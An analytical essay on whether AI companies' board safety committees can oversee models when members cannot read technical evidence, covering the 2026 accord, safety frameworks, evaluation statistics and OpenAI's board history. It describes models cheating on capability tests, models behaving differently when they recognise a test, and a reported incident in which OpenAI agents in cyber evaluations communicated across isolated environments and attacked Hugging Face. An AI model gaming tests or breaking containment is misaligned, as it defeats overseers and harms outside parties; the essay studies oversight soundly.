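# Can an AI developer's safety committee work when its members cannot evaluate the technical evidence?

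## What an AI safety committee is asked to judge

An AI safety committee is part of a company's board of directors, or of a body above the board, and oversees the safety of the company's AI models. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to have one when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the executives who came to the White House but did not sign.

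The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits. In the first, a company's own staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, watching in particular for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently makes the same check. In the fourth, each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will oversee and hear from the people who run the controls and both sets of auditors, and will "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

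That sentence sets only one qualification for the committee, independence. It does not require any member to know machine learning or be able to read a test result. An independent director is usually someone who doesn't work for the company and has no substantial business with it. Independence is a sensible requirement for an overseer, but it makes expertise harder to find, since many of the people who can read this evidence unaided work for AI developers or did until recently.

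The committee cannot rely on an agreed standard either. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal commentary, notes that the accord creates no legal duty or penalty and contains no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not specify a single testing method. Directors who hear that the controls are "operating as intended" will have to find out for themselves what the auditor checked and how thoroughly.

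In December the White House announced that the companies would aim to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company's board committee would aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance with the accord. Compliance is the easier thing to judge, because a director with no technical background can find out in an afternoon whether a team exists and whether an auditor has a contract. Judging whether the auditor's findings show that a model is under control is much harder. The promise to remedy "issues identified" doesn't help with this, because somebody has to identify the issues first.

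An expert member of a committee can use their own training to assess the technical evidence, while a lay member needs help to assess it, however able they are in other fields. A retired judge or a former finance chief would ordinarily be a lay member.

### The board's committee and management's own group

Management, meaning the executives and staff who build the models, run the tests and brief the committee, may well have its own safety group, which is easily confused with the committee. OpenAI has both. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test reports, judges how capable a model is and what risk remains with safeguards in place, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership can also decide without the group. The equivalent body at G42, an AI company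 based in Abu Dhabi, is called the Frontier AI Governance Board, but it is a committee of managers, made up of the general counsel and three executives responsible for AI and technology risk.

The two differ mainly in whom their members answer to. The members of a management group work, directly or indirectly, for the chief executive whose product launch they may want to delay. Directors can dismiss the chief executive as a last resort, but they see the evidence late and in its shortest form. At Anthropic, under the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. So the people with the most authority over a release are usually the furthest from the evidence about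 it. Most directors do not have a doctorate in machine learning, but they would be just as far from the evidence if they did.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are published policies on how each company will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%. Only three developers scored above 10% on oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI scored 90% because its Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and call for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The South Korean internet company Naver also scored 90%, because its board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received the reports and approved changes to the policy, but the policy, from May 2025, named no committee for the task. Anthropic issued a new version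 in February 2026, and it does have a safety and risk committee.

This count covers only written commitments, so it is limited evidence of what companies do. A company may have a working committee and leave it out of its framework, or describe a committee that does very little. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present and say they could not tell whether it was any good. Still, the nine included Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, four of the six companies that signed the accord, and their published frameworks contained almost nothing on the fourth layer.

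### Evaluations, thresholds and safety cases

The basic unit of technical evidence is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a model might be able to break into a company's network with no human help. Meta's framework, in the passage that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, describes the outcome to prevent as the fully automated compromise of a corporate network with up-to-date defences. Testers cannot properly try that on a real company, so they use stand-ins such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is evidence about the danger only to the extent that the exercise resembles a real attack, and somebody with technical training has to judge how close the resemblance is.

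A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in a company's safety policy, at which the company must add safeguards or halt. Ideally, each capability threshold is paired with a safeguard threshold, so that if a model reaches a given level of capability, its safeguards must reach a given level of strength. Most thresholds in the published frameworks are looser than this. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as a typical phrase, which does not specify how much help to a wrongdoer counts as meaningful. No developer scored above 10% for setting a measurable safeguard requirement, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

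When thresholds are this loose, deciding whether a result crosses one takes judgment. If the committee does not make that decision, management will.

But part of that decision, how much risk to accept, is a question of values rather than a technical one, and engineers have no special authority over it. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe when it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Stelling and colleagues could not find in the framework what probability of such harm the company would accept, and all twelve developers scored below 25% for stating how much risk they were prepared to run. A lay member can ask management at any meeting what chance of severe harm the company is accepting and who decided.

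A safety case combines evaluations and thresholds into a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument. In the break-in example, an inability argument would be that the model failed the exercises, so it lacks the skill to break into a network. A control argument would be that safeguards will stop the harm even if the model has the skill. An alignment argument would be that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

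The inability argument fails if the testers did not try hard enough to get the model's best performance, and the control argument fails if their attacks on the safeguards were too weak. The alignment argument fails if the model behaves differently in use than it did in testing. All three are weaker because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A safety case is written in ordinary prose, with premises and a conclusion, so an intelligent lay member can follow it and find it persuasive. That is part of what makes it risky for them, because the weak point may be a single figure in a supporting report.

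### No successes in ten attempts

Suppose the safety case rests on the statement that the model attempted the break-in exercise ten times and never succeeded. Most readers will take this to mean that the model cannot do it.

Let *p* be the model's true success rate on the exercise, the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers went on for ever. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A standard way to find out which values of *p* the result leaves open is to look for the value at which a clean run of failures would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives

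*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. By this usual standard, the result is compatible with a model that succeeds on one attempt in four.

The bound is not an estimate. The true rate may well be zero, and nothing here makes 25.9% likely. The point is how little ten failures rule out. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row in about 11% of such tests, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would do so in about 35% of them. More attempts bring the bound down, but slowly:

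| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest true success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three divided by the number of attempts is close to the bound once there are about thirty attempts or more, and calculating it requires no logarithms.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on who will use the model. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who can try a hundred times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a company set a 1% limit on the jailbreak success rate, its testers would need 299 attempts without a single success to claim with 95% confidence that the model met it.

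All of this makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the attempts in the test resemble real ones. Ten tries with the same prompt reveal little about what a different prompt would do. Testers also have to match the effort and tools of a real attacker, which people in the field call elicitation. If they don't, no formula can correct the result. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, five of the twelve developers scored zero for explaining how their elicitation would match a real attacker's effort and tools.

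A lay member could learn the arithmetic above in ten minutes. They need the briefing to tell them the number of attempts, and a report that omits it is dangerous.

### One model with three time horizons

The other example is harder. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses a figure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take such a person two hours. Boards understandably like this kind of figure because it is a single number in familiar units and can go on a chart.

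Suppose an evaluator measures a new model's time horizon and finds that the model cheated in some runs, meaning it reached a passing score by a route the task did not allow. Depending on how the evaluator counts those runs, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or 270 hours. The evaluator reports all three and warns that none is robust. The case is invented, but the difficulty does not depend on the exact figures.

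In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is close to seven weeks. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would be well below it on one way of counting and well above it on the other two. Management could present any of the three figures without saying anything false.

More attempts would close the gap in the break-in exercise but not this one, which comes from a scoring rule. More than one rule is defensible. Someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do would count a run that ended in cheating as a failure. Someone worried about dangerous capability may not, because getting around a test's conditions is itself a skill, and arguably a more troubling one than the test was meant to measure. Choosing between the rules requires knowing how the model cheated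 and what the figure will be used for.

A lay member who sees all three numbers and the evaluator's warning can tell that something is unsettled, though probably not which figure to believe. A member who sees only the 11.3 can't tell that there were other figures to choose from. This difference depends on who wrote the briefing and what they put in it, not on the members' ability.

### What it means for a committee to function

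A safety committee should count as working if its members can notice that evidence is missing, see that a result does not support the conclusion drawn from it, obtain an independent reading of the evidence, and overrule management. Meeting every month, keeping minutes and reading everything that management sends is not enough, because a committee can do all of this and still have no effect. Not all of the four abilities require technical skill.

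Noticing that evidence is missing takes some technical knowledge. Many gaps are predictable, and a lay member can find them with a good list of questions. How many attempts did the testers make? Did anyone outside the company repeat the test? Which other ways of counting did you consider, and what results did they give? These questions would have exposed the problem in both examples. But a list covers only the gaps its writer foresaw. Tests of new models can mislead in new ways, and a member who doesn't know how evaluations are normally run is unlikely to notice that a step is missing.

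Technical skill matters most for recognizing when a result does not support the conclusion. The ten-attempts case is about as easy as this gets, because the flaw is elementary probability and a formula corrects it. Deciding whether a capture-the-flag exercise resembles a real attack, or whether a cheated run should count, takes knowledge of how the models and the tests work. A lay member can ask management whether the conclusion follows, but management will say that it does, and judging that answer takes the same technical knowledge.

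To get an independent reading of the evidence, a committee mostly needs money, access and the right to bypass management. It might turn to a technical adviser, an expert who helps the members understand the evidence but has no vote, or to an outside assessor, an organisation independent of the developer that tests models or checks the developer's own tests. The accord's third layer provides for such an assessor. The frameworks are weak here too. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If management can edit the assessor's report, the committee does not get an independent reading. The members also still need some technical judgement when they choose an adviser or when two advisers disagree.

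Overruling management takes the legal power to do so, which OpenAI's board has on paper, and the nerve to use it on people who know more about the subject than the directors do. It takes no technical skill, but the power is of little use to members who cannot tell when to use it. If they lack the other three abilities, they can block a release on a hunch, and management will have a fluent answer to every doubt they raise. Or they can defer, which means accepting another person's judgement instead of assessing the evidence themselves. Deference is often reasonable, and nearly everyone defers to a surgeon, but the judgement most readily available to a safety committee is that of management, which the committee exists to check.

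## OpenAI's board before November 2023

In early November 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Three of them ran the company, Sam Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. Brockman also chaired the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. OpenAI had no safety committee until it formed the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, so the whole board was responsible for overseeing safety. Later in November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them. Several people involved have since described, some of them under oath, what information did and did not reach the board, so the case is a good test of whether such a board lacks expertise or information.

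### Who understood the technology

Sutskever was clearly an expert member. He was chief scientist and co-led the team that worked on keeping much more capable future systems under human control. Altman and Brockman also had technical backgrounds.

D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website (*Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted*, 2024). McCauley was a robotics engineer and entrepreneur, and Toner specialised in AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both women were known to worry about the harm AI could do, according to IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*. All three independent directors knew far more about AI than a retired judge would, but it is unclear whether any of them could have read an evaluation unaided. At a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against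 OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. The lawyers argued about whether the question was relevant, and Sutskever never answered it.

The board had plenty of technical expertise, but its most expert members were all executives. An independent director who wanted a more expert colleague's opinion on a technical claim by management would usually have had to ask a member of management. The board apparently saw this problem. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that the directors deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add, and that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates. This second-hand summary doesn't give their reasons.

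### What the directors say they were not told

Toner's complaints are mostly about facts that anyone could have understood. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes at length from a May 2024 podcast on which she said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly know how well those processes were working.

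Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand, according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*. She is close to Musk, who was suing the company, but her account matches Toner's. It is less clear how much the omission mattered for safety. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that OpenAI already had, and management may have considered it a minor release.

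The complaints about safety processes are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

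Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. TBPN Digest says that Altman and Brockman didn't mention this in a six-hour board meeting, and that an independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her concern that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

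Catching these problems required no knowledge of machine learning. Toner found out whether the reviewers had approved one enhancement or three by asking to see the record. An expert in neural networks who took Altman's word for it would still have been wrong. The India test was harder to catch because nobody had mentioned it, so the directors had no claim to check and no reason to ask for papers.

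Expertise might have mattered more if the board had got as far as judging the content of the reviews. According to Lopatto's (2026) live blog of the trial, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director reading that body's conclusions would have needed to know how rough its methods were. But the public accounts contain no case of the independent directors misreading a full technical report. Their complaints are about the earlier stage of finding out whether a review had taken place and what it had decided.

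### A warning from outside

Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes an episode that can't be blamed on management alone. In autumn 2022, he spent two months on OpenAI's red team, which looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. He found that an early version would help with almost any request, however vicious. A later version, which OpenAI said should refuse unsafe requests, still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. He told the company that he supported the launch but that it was nowhere near having the model under control. When he asked whether there were set conditions for release, OpenAI would not tell him.

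Labenz then went to a member of the board. The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and had heard that it was strong, but had never used it. Labenz, a customer, had had access for more than two months. The director was confident of getting access on request. After OpenAI's staff said Labenz was not to be trusted, the director thanked him for the feedback and said OpenAI would handle the matter internally. OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company.

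This account comes from Labenz, who was a party to the dispute, and a director who had never met him had some reason to be careful. Still, Labenz had no stake in the launch and had offered the board an independent reading of the evidence, and the director let the people he was criticising decide whether he was credible. The director could have checked part of what Labenz said by getting access to the model and typing in his questions, which takes no training. Labenz blames Altman for not making clear that GPT-4 needed the board's attention, and the director for not trying it.

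### What the chief scientist did not know

The best evidence that expertise was not enough comes from Sutskever, who could have assessed a model's test results better than almost anyone. In autumn 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. One section dealt with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go through the Deployment Safety Board.

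Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was his source. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she contacted Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

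Sutskever had not checked Murati's account with Kwon. In October 2025 a lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and he said he didn't know, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, though at the time he had thought he did. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

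Sutskever, too, was deferring to a trusted colleague, Murati, on a question of fact, so his memo and her testimony are not two independent sources on GPT-4 Turbo. Murati may well be right, and she testified under oath, but the independent directors were relying on one executive's account of what another had said.

The independent directors could have heard some of this much earlier. Sutskever, an expert member of the board, testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had spoken to Toner and McCauley only infrequently that year before he and Toner discussed Altman's management. For months he kept his grave doubts about Altman from the independent directors because he did not think he had the votes.

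Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume a harsher version of the GPT-4 Turbo story, in which Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and he replied that he did not need to. He was right on the narrow point, because a lay member can judge whether a chief executive may mislead people about a review. But he was answering a hypothetical, and according to Murati the review did take place.

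### The dismissal and the review

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They would not say much more. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives told them at one meeting that the whole executive team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all staff, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal the board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

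The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

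OpenAI has relied on these findings since. After Toner's podcast interview, Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, said the company was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Toner and McCauley also criticised Altman in The Economist, where Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers replied that they did not accept the pair's claims about events at OpenAI. Altman has said that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund. When the review ended, he conceded that he could have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

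The review's findings and the former directors' accounts agree more than this exchange suggests. In December 2023, Toner said that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Directors can lose confidence in the person who tells them about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The review's best-known finding concerns the board's motive, but the summary does not state whether Altman gave the directors wrong information about the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded on that question.

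The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't settle what the directors knew in 2022 and 2023 either, because his claim was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The jury sided with Altman in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

### Why the decision did not hold

The old board had the legal power to overrule management and used it, but it lacked a case it could show to other people. Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he had built it from many small pieces of evidence, which are hard to present in half an hour to a room of angry executives. He knew of nobody on the board who had interviewed the witnesses he named, so the directors had suspicions and screenshots but no findings. Sutskever, their main source, then signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

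Sutskever thought that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Such experience is different from expertise in machine learning, and several years of running large companies might have supplied it. He himself had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalls, that it would be consistent. That position may be defensible for a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at stake.

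A fuller explanation might not have saved the decision. Campbell, who worked on safety and might have been expected to support the board, also signed the letter. According to SarkariForms, she told the jury she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The merits of the board's complaint were irrelevant to employees like her because the company seemed about to collapse. But without published reasons, even a sympathetic employee had little to weigh against that fear.

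The board could have ordered a review like WilmerHale's before it dismissed Altman instead of afterward. Outside lawyers could have questioned Kwon and asked for the Deployment Safety Board's records. But such a review depends on management's cooperation, so directors who get all their information through the chief executive cannot easily use one to investigate him. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he knew of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear".

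The next board had more corporate experience. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. Campbell testified that she had worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked the same kind of safety experience. The new board also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, so they could report problems without going through the executives they worked for.

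## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. At first the committee was hardly separate from management. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself) and five of the company's technical leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first job was to spend 90 days reviewing safety processes that several of its members ran.

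This version of the committee had a great deal of expertise, nearly all of it from people who worked for Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined from outside the company over the summer. In September the board made the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members, with Kolter as chair alongside D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five staff were no longer members. According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, the committee also gained the power to delay launches, where previously it could only make recommendations.

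The committee lost most of its technical knowledge at the same time as it gained independence and authority. For the next two years, only one member was clearly a technical expert.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to the committee. He researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The members are now probably Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, though no public list confirms all five. The foundation's announcement mentions only Kolter and Christiano. The other three were still foundation directors that month, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, and nothing public indicates that any of them has left the committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still named Kolter as chair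 in November.

### What each member can assess

Kolter studies robustness, which is whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone attacks it. In 2023 his team found automated ways to get past the safeguards of large language models, as OpenAI (2024) noted when he joined the board. He knows what a serious attack on safeguards looks like, so he is very well placed to judge a control argument. His published work is less useful for judging how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and he would need a biologist's help with that.

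Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later worked on evaluations of frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He should be able to assess an alignment argument and tell whether testers tried hard enough to find out what a model can do.

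Nakasone only partly fits either category. He commanded US Cyber Command, so he may understand real attacks on computer networks better than either researcher, and could judge whether a practice exercise resembles one. But commanding cyber operations takes different skills from carrying them out, and he would probably need help to judge whether the testers had got the best performance from the model.

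Seligman, a lawyer, can judge whether a review followed its own procedure and whether management kept its commitments. D'Angelo runs a software company and is the only member who also sat on the board in 2023, so he knows firsthand how information can fail to reach directors. It is still unclear, as it was then, whether he could interpret an evaluation without help. These assessments are inferences from the members' careers, and any member may have learned a good deal on the job.

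### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If a model is good at breaking into computer systems, for example, OpenAI's staff first run evaluations to find out whether it has reached one of two thresholds, High or Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

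The Safety Advisory Group, which is part of management, then reviews the safeguards and recommends release, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains.

Management also briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can ask for more information and require further safeguards, a delay or a halt. Kolter has testified about requests for data "prior to final review", so the committee apparently reviews a model again shortly before launch.

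By that point the testers, the advisory group and the chief executive have each made a judgement, and a briefing could easily report only the chief executive's. The committee can call for reports, so it would be worth asking for the advisory group's original recommendation every time. If the chief executive has rejected that recommendation, a lay member can see the disagreement without understanding the tests, and can ask both sides to explain it.

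It should be clearer who has the final say on releases. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says it is the committee, not the chief executive. Both accounts can be true if the chief executive decides to release a model and the committee can stop him. The committee's control over releases would then depend greatly on what happens when it does nothing.

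Lay members can do their job much more easily if OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release a model than if it can release the model unless the committee objects. When approval is required, a member who doesn't understand the evidence can withhold it until somebody explains the evidence properly. Otherwise, the same member has to come up with an objection and argue with people who know far more. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the committee authority to delay a release, which sounds like a right to object. In its 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI promised "an effective approval right", but the contract that defines this right isn't public.

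The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but the latest published version that Not For Private Gain could examine in September dated from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. California can fine OpenAI for violating the Frontier Governance Framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, that document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Those steps therefore rest mostly on OpenAI's own promise.

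### The conditions set by California and Delaware

The committee's powers have a firmer basis. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it once OpenAI had accepted a set of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on the committee:

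- The committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company, and oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has an effective approval right, set out in a contract, over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
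- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as that board.
- On safety and security, the committee and the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The foundation must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

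The power to halt a release even when it meets the thresholds is the most useful of these powers to a committee that cannot settle technical disputes. Management chooses the tests, writes the thresholds and decides how to count the results. If the committee could act only when a model had crossed a threshold, every intervention would become an argument about measurement, which management would usually win. Under the memorandum, a member can accept management's figures and still conclude that the risk is too high.

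Halting a model that passed the company's thresholds is also harder than enforcing a threshold, because the director can't point to a rule the company wrote. They need their own reasons to stop a launch that may be worth billions of dollars. A lay member could cite management's failure to state how much risk it is accepting.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. But Kolter told O'Brien, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. That is consistent with the memorandum, which bases the committee's powers on a board resolution of September 2024. OpenAI mainly gave up the freedom to take those powers away quietly.

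The conditions do less to separate the committee from the company. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both the company's board and the foundation's. On safety and security they must disregard the company's profits, but on other matters they have duties to a business with an interest in releasing its models. The memorandum requires directors with this double role to take annual training from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

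OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends. The memorandum provides for the Attorney General's office to meet regularly with senior people from the company, and twice a year with members of the foundation's mission and strategy committee, but it does not provide for meetings with the safety committee. If management withheld information the safety committee needed, its members would have no scheduled meeting at which to tell California.

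### What is known about the decisions of 2026

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said its requests for information or more data had led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

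Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. The informal delays are especially encouraging because they suggest that members notice when evidence is missing and wait for it. But the quoted testimony does not identify the models or the concerns. Management may have offered no resistance because it respects the committee, or because the committee never asked for anything that management badly wanted to refuse. His testimony also predates OpenAI's most difficult decisions of the year.

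The first of these came in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. There had been warnings since May, when staff noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming its cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

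Not For Private Gain, which assembled this chronology from OpenAI's reports and the press, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation that followed.

Any director could have understood that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with one another. Recognising how much this mattered was harder, and the OpenAI staff who noticed it apparently did not. An expert member might have seen it as a containment failure rather than a curiosity, but only if management had reported it. Briefings on major releases gave management no obvious occasion to report a strange event in the middle of a test. A lay member could have created one by making a standing request for reports of every case in which a model got around its restrictions.

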